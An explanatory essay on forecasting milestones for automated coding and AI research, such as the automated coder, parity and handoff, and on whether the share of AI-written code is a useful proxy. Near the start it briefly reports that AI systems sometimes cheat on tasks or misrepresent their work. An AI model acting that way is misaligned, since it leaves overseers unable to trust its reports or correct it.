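# Milestones for the automation of coding, and whether the share of AI-written or AI-reviewed code is a good proxy

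## Why do forecasters single out the automation of coding?

The automation of coding is the gradual transfer of software work (writing, testing and correcting programs) from people to AI systems. Forecasters of AI progress often choose one event in that process, such as the arrival of an AI that can do all the coding of a leading AI company, and estimate when it will happen and what would follow. They choose coding over fields such as law or medicine because AI will probably take it over earlier than most other skilled work, and because AI companies build each new generation of AI largely by writing code. An AI that codes well may therefore help to make its own successor.

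### The research loop

Research at an AI company runs in a loop. Someone chooses an experiment, someone writes the code for it, the company's computers run it, and someone interprets the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. For example, a researcher might suspect that a small change to a model's architecture (the layout of its internal calculations) would let it learn from less data. She decides how to test the idea and on how large a model. She or a colleague then writes the change into the training code and debugs it. Running the experiment takes compute, or computing power, which is expensive and which every other team wants too. Finally, she interprets the measurements, which may mean that the idea works, that it works only in small models, or that the code still has a bug.

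*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes two overlapping roles in this loop. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate compute. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. The report notes that there is little detailed data on what the work consists of. The best available estimate of the share of time spent on coding is informal. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, assumes one half in a note on research productivity (Kwa, 2026). He asked people what they found reasonable and took roughly the median, and he calls his uncertainty about the figure substantial.

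### Why coding comes early

Coding happens entirely on computers, so an AI system can do it without a robot or a laboratory. Programs can also be tested quickly, often within minutes, and AI companies can use the results to train models, which make many attempts at a problem and learn from those that succeed. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of fast feedback, whereas in a field such as biology, AI may have to depend on slower, noisier or more expensive evidence from the real world.

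Programmers have also left an enormous written record of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) counts roughly one billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025 on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. AI companies also have a commercial reason to automate coding. They can sell the result to every other firm that employs programmers, and they gain an edge over their rivals by using it themselves. Their own staff are also unusually good users of such a tool. Toner and colleagues point out that these employees know the strengths and weaknesses of their own models, and naturally develop and test new ones on the tasks they know best.

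Researchers expected this order of events some time ago. In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight AI researchers and engineers described their work and said which parts AI might take over. All eight thought that automation over the following five years would concentrate on implementation, meaning coding and debugging, and would leave people to do most of the work of creating hypotheses and analyzing results. They disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) to implement whole experiments from plain-language descriptions, while another called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

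Eight interviews are a small sample, but two years later the optimists look more accurate. Chan and colleagues write that staff at leading AI companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all of their coding. They also report that AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

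According to Owen's interviews, high-level planning takes up relatively little of a researcher's time, yet the productivity of the whole project depends on it. This matters for any forecast based on the automation of coding, because AI could take over most of the hours of research work while people still made the most important decisions.

### What faster coding does for research

A researcher whose code is ready in an hour instead of a week can start the next experiment sooner and try things that nobody would have coded by hand. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, the practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. He could have built only a small number himself.

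Anthropic runs a test that resembles a small research loop, except that a person chooses the goal. At each release, its staff give the company's model, Claude, a program that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the program as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats, while a fixed set of checks confirms that the results are still correct. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. These are the company's own figures, and Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it does not represent a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is more reliable, but it covers only work where a person has already set the goal and the result can be measured by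 timing.

Forecasters are most interested in the feedback loop. A company can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as the model exists, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. If the better model helps produce a still better one, and each round takes less time than the last, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues call this acceleration an "intelligence explosion" if it compresses years of advances into months or less. They grant that older technologies had similar loops, since better chips power better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of the work it would do to make its successor.

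Even if AI writes all the code, the experiments still have to be run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers about a scenario of faster research, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the sceptic's case that machine learning is an empirical field, experiments take compute, and past a certain point it makes no difference how many AIs are writing them. However, the essay argues that this limit is unlikely to bind before a late stage, because clever work can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than labour can replace other inputs elsewhere in the economy.

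The dispute depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, which outsiders cannot yet determine. If they must, the limited data suggest, according to Chan and colleagues, that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion. If small experiments reveal enough about large models, limited compute would slow progress much less. Even forecasters who take rapid acceleration seriously account for this constraint. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, further gains in coding matter less and less once a company runs short of compute for its experiments.

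### Amdahl's law

The steps other than coding limit how much its automation can speed up the whole process, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives that limit. Suppose an experiment takes ten working days from idea to conclusion, and four of those days (40%) are coding. If coding becomes instant, six days remain, so the whole experiment goes 10/6, or about 1.67, times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Making coding ten times as fast already gives 1.56, so most of the gain comes well before coding is instant. If coding is half of the work, as Kwa guesses, the limit is 2.

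Anthropic has run into this effect. As its staff produced more code, the people who review it became the new bottleneck. Employees also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

The simple form of the law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which may not hold. Kwa shows that if the other half of a researcher's work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the amount of code he produces, provided he produces only code he can use. Anthropic reports eight times as much code per person. Either researchers have found worthwhile uses for the extra code, in which case the twofold limit is too low, or much of that code is padding or barely useful. Kwa thinks the new uses are a real effect, but that padding and barely useful code could shrink it considerably.

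The ceiling also rises if AI improves the other steps. Critics of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which automated coding leads to much faster AI research, doubted that AI would improve those steps quickly enough. The title of one essay, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, sums up their objection. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, from the same debate, accepts that excellent choices of experiment could make up for some slowness elsewhere. It also proposes a strict reading of the scenario, under which an AI counts as a superhuman coder only if it beats every research engineer at every pure engineering task, including the one at which AI is weakest.

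### Milestones, proxies and models

Discussions of automated coding often fail to distinguish between milestones, proxies and models. A milestone is a defined event or level of ability whose date a forecaster estimates. A proxy is a quantity that is easier to observe and that the forecaster tracks in the meantime. A model is the rule for estimating the milestone's date from the proxy. In flood forecasting, the milestone is the river topping its bank, the proxy is the reading on a gauge upstream, and the model is the formula that turns that reading into a date.

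In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when a single milestone, the "automated coder" (roughly, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers), would arrive. It used three proxies, which were the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the speedup that programmers get from AI, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Researchers can measure task length fairly well, but the project admits that nobody knows which length corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite length does. The speedup has a clearer threshold but is harder to measure. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers. The dates are conditional, because the project now forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible.

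Six further terms recur in these forecasts.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate | A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours |
| Coding uplift | The factor by which AI speeds up the coding work of a team; 1x means no effect | A team that codes in one week what used to take two has an uplift of 2x |
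| AI research uplift | The factor by which AI speeds up progress in AI software as a whole | A company that makes a year's software progress in eight months, thanks to AI, has an uplift of 1.5x |
| Research taste | Skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results | One researcher drops a bad idea after a single cheap test, and another spends a month on it |
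| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms | Twice the compute and algorithms twice as efficient make four times the effective compute |
| Takeoff | The period from the automation of AI research to far superhuman AI, and how fast it passes | If AI research becomes fully automatic one January and AI far surpasses people by the next, takeoff lasts a year |

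A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much faster. Drawing on METR's measurements, Anthropic puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024 and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours two years later.

Uplift in coding is easy to confuse with uplift in research as a whole, but it can be much larger. Researchers do more than code, so faster coding speeds up only part of their work, and research also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, if the supply of compute stays the same, researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast.

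A forecaster who wants an early sign of faster AI research has to choose which milestone to forecast. A milestone that comes too early may change little, because people and compute still limit the speed of the rest of the research process, and one that comes too late gives no warning. Companies publish a number that seems to measure progress directly. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Does the share of code that AI writes or reviews show how near the milestone is?

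## What counts as a superhuman coder or an automated coder?

How close a milestone is depends on how it is defined, and forecasters have changed the definition. The *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, forecast a "superhuman coder" (SC). In December 2025, the AI Futures Project made an "automated coder" (AC) its main coding milestone. Both are AI systems that could replace a company's programmers, but a superhuman coder must be far more productive than the people it replaces, while an automated coder only has to match them.

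### The superhuman coder

A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, also defines it numerically. With 5% of its compute budget, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would, on average, do the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

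The agents must therefore code as well as the best engineer and handle coding tasks in every researcher's area of expertise. A system that wrote excellent training code but could not program the company's chips would not qualify.

Speed here means how quickly an agent finishes tasks. If a job takes the best engineer 15 hours, an agent should finish it in half an hour. An agent that types a hundred times as fast as a person could still miss this target if it spent most of its time correcting its own mistakes. Because the figure is an average, an agent may be slower on some tasks if it is faster on others.

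The last two requirements, the number of agents and the compute they use, must be met together. A company with 200 research engineers would have to be able to run 6,000 agents at once on no more than a twentieth of its compute, so each agent would have to use little compute.

The AI Futures Project later restated the milestone in terms of productivity. A superhuman coder, working on its own, is as productive as a company whose coders all match its best one, with each of them sped up 30 times and copied 30 times. That is 900 times as much coding labour, before counting the gain in quality. Coding speeds up by less than that, because programmers working in parallel have to wait for one another and fit their work together. As a rule of thumb, the project treats multiplying the number of coders as equivalent to a speedup by the square root of that multiple. Thirty copies therefore count as a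 speedup of about 5.5, which combined with the 30-fold speed of each copy makes coding roughly 160 times as fast.

The definition does not require skill at choosing and prioritising experiments, though Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company.

### The automated coder

An automated coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point when such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

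The choice is hypothetical, and concerns only whether a company would give up its engineers or its AI if it had to give up one. A real company can keep both, and probably would for as long as the engineers added enough to justify their salaries.

The AI Futures Project needed a more measurable definition for its model. Suppose a leading company, as it is today, replaced all its human coders with an AI that could use 5% of the company's compute. The AI is an automated coder if the company would then progress as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI.

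The AI is compared with programmers who have no AI, even though hardly any programmers at these companies work that way. If the human team kept its AI tools, it would have everything the AI-only team has, plus its own skills. The AIs alone could then match it only when human coders contributed nothing, which would be a much later milestone.

The definition limits compute because compute can make up for a lack of skill. A mediocre system might match a team of engineers if the company ran millions of copies and kept the few attempts that worked, but this would leave little compute for the training and experiments that the code is meant to support. The project allows 5% of compute for coding and only 1% for a later milestone, automating the choice and interpretation of experiments, because companies currently spend less human labour on that work than on coding.

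Placing the AI in today's version of the company also keeps the standard fixed. A company in 2029 will probably have far more compute, so 5% of it would run many more AIs. But if forecasters take "today" to mean the date of each new forecast, the test becomes slightly easier every year.

| | Superhuman coder (SC) | Automated coder (AC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The company's best engineer | The company's whole coding staff, working without AI |
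| Speed | 30 times as fast, averaged over tasks | Enough for the company to progress as fast as with its human coders |
| Number of agents | 30 for every human research engineer | Any number that fits the compute limit |
| Share of the company's compute | 5% | 5% |
| Choosing experiments | Not required | Not required |

### A company that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose a company has 100 coders, who need 20 working days to write a month's code without AI. They all spend 19 of those days on ordinary programming and one day tracking down obscure faults in training runs. The company also has an AI system that can do all the ordinary programming in one day, using 5% of the company's compute, but needs 19 days to find the faults with the same compute.

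The AIs and the humans each take 20 days when working without the other. The company has just reached the automated coder milestone, although its human coders are still 19 times as fast as the AIs at finding faults. The AIs make up for this by being faster at everything else.

The same company is far from having a superhuman coder. Its AIs take 20 days to finish the month's code. If all its coders were as good as the best one and worked 30 times as fast, they would finish it in less than a day, even without the 30 copies.

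If the company keeps both, the AIs do the ordinary programming in a day while the humans find the faults. Assuming neither group has to wait for the other, the month's code is ready in one day instead of 20. Coding uplift is then 20x, but the AIs alone are no faster than the humans alone, so firing the coders would make the company's coding 20 times slower.

This example uses invented numbers, but the forecasters also expect a large uplift by the time an automated coder arrives. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published in August, gives 20x as the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters. The project's full model gives 32x. The forecasters think the true figure is a little lower than 32x, because the model doesn't account for the possibility that AIs do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. If slow work on the last few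 tasks is good enough, AIs can presumably match the human staff before they become quite so fast at everything else.

An automated coder may be worse than people at some coding tasks, but it must be able to do every essential one. If the AIs could not find the faults at all, for example, the code would never be finished without people, and the company would fail the test however fast the AIs did the rest.

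### Why the forecasters switched

The AI Futures Project introduced the automated coder as a milestone with a weaker efficiency requirement than the superhuman coder, and its forecasters considered the new milestone more appropriate. They have not argued the point at length, but a likely reason is that compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck in their model, so making automated coding 30 times as fast adds little. Coding automation is therefore likely to change the course of research before the superhuman coder arrives.

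The two milestones are very far apart in productivity, yet the August update calls the superhuman coder only "somewhat stronger". The description makes sense if AI quickly becomes faster and cheaper. In 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic separately estimated how long companies would need to get from an AI that could do the coding at human cost and speed to one that met the targets for speed and number. Their medians were 6.9 and 6 months at 2024's pace of progress, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave 13.5 months. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to four years.

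On those medians, the switch moves the milestone forward by perhaps half a year to a year. The figure is rough because an automated coder may be weaker than the AI from which those medians are counted. Even so, a date forecast in 2025 for the superhuman coder and one forecast in 2026 for the automated coder refer to different events, so part of the difference between them comes from the definitions.

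### Can anyone tell when it has happened?

A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how the forecasters would know that an automated coder had arrived, since companies might never clearly prefer to lay off their engineers. The objection is fair, because no company is likely to dismiss its engineers or ban AI for a few months to find out which it needs more. Asking managers would be easier, but they would be guessing about a situation they had never seen, and they might have commercial reasons to exaggerate.

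The version with compute and productivity is easier to test, at least on a small scale. A company could give one project to AIs alone and a similar one to engineers without AI, and compare the results. But engineers who work without AI are becoming rare. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) in February that he had not edited a line of code by hand since November. If he went back to working by hand, he would probably be slow at first, and the AIs would win partly because he was out of practice.

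Finding volunteers is another difficulty. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions a METR study that found a speedup of only 1.04x to 1.2x from AI. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A trial in which people had to give up AI for months would probably put off even more of them.

Observers can watch for coding uplift, but the 20x threshold is an estimate and is not part of the definition. An uplift of 20x would be strong evidence that AIs could replace the coding staff, but someone would still have to check that the AIs could do the work without people.

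The same reader asked whether it would count as automated coding if AI made development 10 or 100 times as fast while the company still needed its engineers. Under the definition, it would not. Suppose that finding faults made up 1% of the imaginary company's coding and that AI could not do it at all. If AI did everything else fast enough, the company could write code 100 times as fast as before, but it would still fail the test because it could not lay off the people who find the faults. Forecasters who care about the speed of research might want to know about such a company long before it passed the test.

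### What belongs to coding?

Writing code is only part of a programmer's job, which also includes deciding what to build, turning vague requests into precise specifications, finding mistakes and checking that the result is safe to use. A milestone for "coding" could include all of these activities or hardly any of them.

Lifland and Jurkovic count carrying out experiments as part of the superhuman coder's work, but not choosing them. Their list of steps towards the milestone shows that they include a broad range of work under coding. First, AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks. It then completes software projects that take a person about a month, with clear instructions and tests that show whether the code works. Next, the codebase grows to more than 500,000 lines. After that, the AI has to work without tests and with only a vague,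 high-level description of what the project should deliver. Later steps add several interdependent projects and the exact work done inside AI companies.

A superhuman coder must therefore work out a specification for itself and find its own bugs, but it does not have to decide whether the project is worth doing.

The definition of an automated coder has no such list, but its test of replacing the whole staff has a similar effect. If programmers spend half their time checking code, their replacement has to check code too. Claude Code writes all of Cherny's code, so his coding is already automated on a narrow definition. But he still checks the code, and he told Fortune that he did not think people could yet be "totally hands-off", so his job is not yet automated by the staff test.

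Checking may be the last part of coding to be automated. One forecaster in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will hold back the automated coder, meaning roughly whether AIs judge evidence soundly and do what people intend. A company might then have AIs with all the necessary technical skill and still be unwilling to let them work without human programmers.

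The border between coding and research taste is less clear. A programmer who implements an experiment makes many small decisions, such as which measurements to record and whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug. These decisions need some of the judgment that the definitions assign to researchers. This matters little in practice if Lifland and Jurkovic are right that the first superhuman coder will have reasonable research taste, but if an AI masters coding well before it develops that judgment, people will disagree about whether it has reached the milestone.

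### Who directs the AIs once the coders are gone?

Only the coders leave in the hypothetical layoff. The researchers and managers who stay presumably direct the AIs as they directed the human coders. The definitions do not specify how much direction the AIs may receive, though an AI that needs one sentence of instruction a week is very different from one that needs an hour of correction every morning.

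A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a discussion of the December model, asked whether an AI that can take over a three-year project gets as much feedback from a manager as a person would, or manages with less. The model's developers replied that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises with its capability and reaches 100% at the automated coder milestone. They agreed that modeling how people delegate work to AI and review it would be more accurate, but said they had not finished such a model in time, so the amount of supervision remains an open question.

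The productivity test partly answers how much human help the AIs may have, because it compares the progress of the whole company. Researchers who spend their days writing instructions and correcting code have less time for research. If the AIs need much more attention than the human coders did, the company slows down and the AIs fail the test. The test therefore seems to allow them about as much help as the people they replace received.

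The layoff test works only if it is clear who the coders are. Many researchers at AI companies also write code, so laying off everyone with the title of software engineer would leave many people who can program. Suppose the imaginary company also employs 50 researchers who are as good as its coders at finding faults. After laying off all 100 coders, it could let the AIs do the ordinary programming while the researchers found the faults in two days. The company would easily pass a literal layoff test even if its AIs could not find any faults. The test therefore has to remove all human coding, whatever the job titles of the people who do it. The productivity version comes closer to this because it requires the AIs to match the human coders on their own.

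## What other milestones are in use, and how much does the choice move the date?

The superhuman coder and the automated coder both concern programming. Other milestones cover AI research as a whole or measure its speed, and AI companies have set some for themselves. A forecaster with a single view of AI progress can give dates years apart for different milestones.

### What a company would lose without its people

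Writing on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra starts by imagining that all the humans in a field of work disappear. In every major sector of the economy, she writes, output would fall to zero, as it would have at any time in the past. Tractors and harvesters have raised farm yields enormously, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and people would starve.

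Her post, *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, describes how this could change. AIs reach "adequacy" in a field when they can make some progress in it without people, even if that progress is slow and wasteful. They reach "parity" when losing the AIs would slow the field more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when progress would speed up if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person who teams up with a computer weakens its play unless they agree to every move. Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production (the chip factories, power plants and other industry that AI depends on), which makes six milestones.

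A company can still depend heavily on its staff when its AIs reach parity. Suppose it makes 100 units of progress a year with staff and AIs together, and its staff would make 40 units without AI. The AIs are adequate if they can make any progress alone, and they reach parity when they can make 40 units alone. Firing everyone then would still cut progress by 60%. If people relied on AI so heavily that they could make only 10 units without it, the AIs would reach parity at 10 units, and firing everyone would cut progress by 90%.

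Earlier in 2026, Cotra had used a stricter test for the "full automation of AI R&D" (research and development). The leading AI company passes if firing all its technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. In the example, the AIs alone would need to make more than 75 units. Cotra calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary". Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, sets the figure for full automation at about 5%, or 95 units in the example.

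Cotra did not think that AI research had reached even adequacy. If agents had to replace everyone, she expected them to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. She was not sure, though, because tens of thousands of agents writing a lot of terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years.

### Parity and the automated coder

The tests for an automated coder and for parity both compare AIs working without people to people working without AI. The test for an automated coder removes only the human coders, while the test for parity also removes the researchers, so the AIs have to choose the experiments and interpret the results as well as write the code. A company whose AIs could write any program but had no idea which experiments were worth running could do without its coders but would still be far from parity.

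Greenblatt's version of parity also closes the loophole left by researchers who can code, because it removes everyone at the company who can program or has done machine learning research. He compares losing these people with going back to the AI of 2020, rather than with having no AI at all.

An automated coder will probably come before parity, since AIs that run a whole research programme must also write its code. Greenblatt gives the automated coder a higher probability than parity in every year he forecasts, though one of his readers asked whether it should come after parity instead. The order isn't guaranteed, because an automated coder is limited to 5% of the company's compute and parity has no such limit. AIs that needed half of the company's compute to replace its staff might reach parity without qualifying as an automated coder.

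### How far apart are the dates?

Cotra argues that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take. Her own estimates fit this claim. She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, or roughly two, four and five years from 2026. The effect is so large partly because the forecasts are short. Adding two years to a twenty-year forecast would lengthen it by only a tenth.

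The choice of field matters too. According to Redwood Research, Cotra's median for parity in AI research is early 2030, and her median for parity in AI production is mid-2032. Greenblatt's medians are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a broader milestone that includes production and winning wars. The two forecasters differ by about a year on research, but each puts at least two years between research and the later milestone. These forecasts date from early 2026, and Greenblatt's mostly exclude aggressive government action to slow AI down.

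A change of cutoff can make much less difference. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and about 26% for full automation. The probabilities are only four points apart, although the levels of ability are very different (40 and 95 units in the example above). Presumably he expects AIs to pass quickly from one to the other. One reason to expect this, which Cotra gives, is that parity would amount to having millions of AI researchers instead of thousands. Changing the cutoff moves the date a long way only if progress between the two cutoffs is slow. If a shortage of compute for experiments held research back after parity, the dates for a 25% and a 5% cutoff could be years apart.

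New evidence and new forecasting models can move a date further than a change of definition. Greenblatt nearly doubled his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15%, after several AI models exceeded his expectations. When the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model in December 2025, its date for the full automation of coding became about three to five years later. Switching the milestone from the superhuman coder to the automated coder moves the date by perhaps half a year to a year.

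Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's usually overstates the time between them. Suppose that reaching parity has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and that the step from parity to an AI that outdoes the top human experts has the same odds, however long parity took. The median date for parity is one year away. There is only a 36% chance that both steps take one year, so the median date for the expert-beating AI is 11 years away. Subtraction gives a gap of ten years, although the step from parity has a 60% chance of taking only one.

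Real forecasts are less extreme but have the same long tails. Greenblatt's median dates for parity and for an AI that dominates top experts are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, his median for the time between the two milestones is only about 1.75 years.

### The milestones companies set themselves

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in October 2025 that AI would be able to help with research at the level of an intern by September 2026. He expected a stronger AI researcher to follow by March 2028.

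OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how much direction the system may receive, so an AI that does such tasks reliably would meet it, but so might one that sometimes completes them with help. Even on shorter tasks, which would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful ones over the previous six months.

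OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and describes it as a system that can "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". An earlier announcement, which Toner and colleagues quote, called it a "true automated AI researcher". Because the current description includes supervision, OpenAI could reach this goal well before parity, while people still made the most important decisions. The date is the company's own target, not an independent forecast, and OpenAI will judge for itself whether it has succeeded.

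Anthropic measures the speed of progress instead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more dangerous. According to Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to the policy, the March 2025 update separated the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research from the ability to dramatically speed up "effective scaling" (roughly, the growth of effective compute). Version 3.0, from February 2026, described a doubling of the pace, in which AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

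Some readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it meant capabilities. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that researchers must be 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast. If every doubling of productivity helps by the same proportion, researchers who are twice as productive make research go only about 1.5 times as fast. Capabilities as a whole would probably speed up even less, since they also depend on how quickly the company adds compute.

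Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. In a November stock-market filing, Anthropic said it may soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a milestone called "handoff", which is complete when AI agents develop their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. The AIs must be able to do the work, and the company must also give them the authority to do it. A company could complete the handoff too early, with AIs that are worse than its staff, or keep people in charge long after supremacy.

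According to the paper, leading AI companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028. One of the paper's two sources for those dates is OpenAI's September announcement. But OpenAI's target is an AI researcher that works under human supervision, which is a weaker milestone than a complete handoff because people would still direct the research.

### What makes a milestone useful?

A milestone is worth forecasting if something important changes when it arrives. A doubling of the pace of AI progress clearly qualifies. Milestones that involve replacing people are less certain to qualify, because progress could accelerate substantially before full automation. METR (2026) argued that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked this possibility.

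Outsiders also need to be able to tell when a milestone has been reached, which is especially hard with adequacy. Cotra thinks nobody will notice when AI research reaches that point, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely do it. Even a company's own staff can struggle to judge these thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that it had relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR did not think the risk report sufficiently supported its conclusion about AI research, partly because of the small sample and the framing of a survey about how people used the model.

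Some milestones have a natural dividing line. Parity is the point at which losing the AIs becomes worse than losing the people, so nobody has to choose a number. The superhuman coder milestone depends on several chosen numbers, such as its 30-fold speed. Any cutoff for the share of code written by AI is also a choice. Anthropic's share was above 80% in May 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of more than 90% for November, so cutoffs of 80% and 90% could give dates months apart.

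The milestone must also come early enough for people to act on it. In January 2026, Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* proposed forecasting when a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. That would be enormously important and fairly unambiguous, but she called it "a pretty late milestone" in an interview with Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, and expected weaker ones to matter more directly for policy. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* recommends choosing capabilities on the path from the present, so that people can also calibrate their forecasts along the way.

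Governments and forecasters would like to compare companies, but Pistillo and colleagues note that companies disclose information voluntarily and each uses its own measures. For example, OpenAI reported that in August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, a figure that cannot be compared with Anthropic's share of merged code.

The table scores five milestones as good, fair or poor on each of these points. The scores are rough judgments. "90% of code" means that AI writes 90% of the code a company merges.

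| Milestone | Does it change what happens next? | Can outsiders tell? | Is the cutoff natural? | Is it early enough? | Can companies be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Good: people no longer limit the supply of code | Poor: no company will fire its coders to find out | Fair: a natural crossing point, but with a 5% compute limit | Good: probably before parity | Fair: same test, but different staff |
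| Superhuman coder (SC) | Fair: much of the benefit comes before it | Fair: speed and cost are measurable, but on private work | Poor: several chosen numbers | Fair: later than AC | Fair: each company's best engineer differs |
| Parity in AI research | Good: AIs matter more to research than people do | Poor: requires two imaginary removals | Good: the two losses are equal | Fair: supremacy may follow within a year | Fair: same test, but different staff |
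| 2x acceleration | Good: faster progress is the event itself | Fair: the pace is partly visible, but its cause is not | Poor: 2x is a round number | Fair: progress has already sped up by then | Fair: needs a shared measure of progress |
| 90% of code | Poor: people may still do the decisive work | Fair: easy to publish, but hard to check from outside | Poor: 80% or 95% would serve as well | Good: Anthropic reports having passed it | Poor: unless companies count the same code |

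### Why the important events are hard to verify

None of the five does well on both importance and visibility. The share of code written by AI measures what has already happened, while parity and the automated coder depend on what would happen if a company lost its people or its AIs. Outages of AI tools give a little evidence of how staff cope without them, and public holidays give a little evidence of what agents can do while most people are away, but both are too short. If Cotra was right that agents would get stuck over a period of weeks, AIs might work well through a long weekend and still be far from adequate.

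A doubling of the pace of progress has a similar problem, even though it doesn't require anyone to leave. Outsiders can see that new models are improving faster, but the company may also have bought more chips or hired more researchers. To credit AI with the acceleration, outsiders would need to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

The superhuman coder milestone is easier to test, because a company could compare its agents directly with its best engineer. But the tasks would have to come from the company's private code, so outsiders would need access or would have to trust the company's account.

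Published benchmarks can be used without access to company data, but they don't reproduce the conditions of real work. Toner and colleagues call them leading indicators because AIs acquire an ability before companies use it. Information from inside companies reflects real work, but it arrives later and much of it is proprietary. Both kinds of evidence may give little warning before AI can do the hardest parts of research, such as setting its direction. The workshop report predicts that there will be little data on those tasks until shortly before full automation. It suggests watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them.

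The events of 2026 show that an easily observed milestone can be far from an important one. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's merged code by November, yet people at the leading companies still set the overall direction of research and made the most important decisions. Anyone using 90% of code as the milestone could have confirmed it from a company announcement, but would not have learned whether Anthropic could do without its coders.

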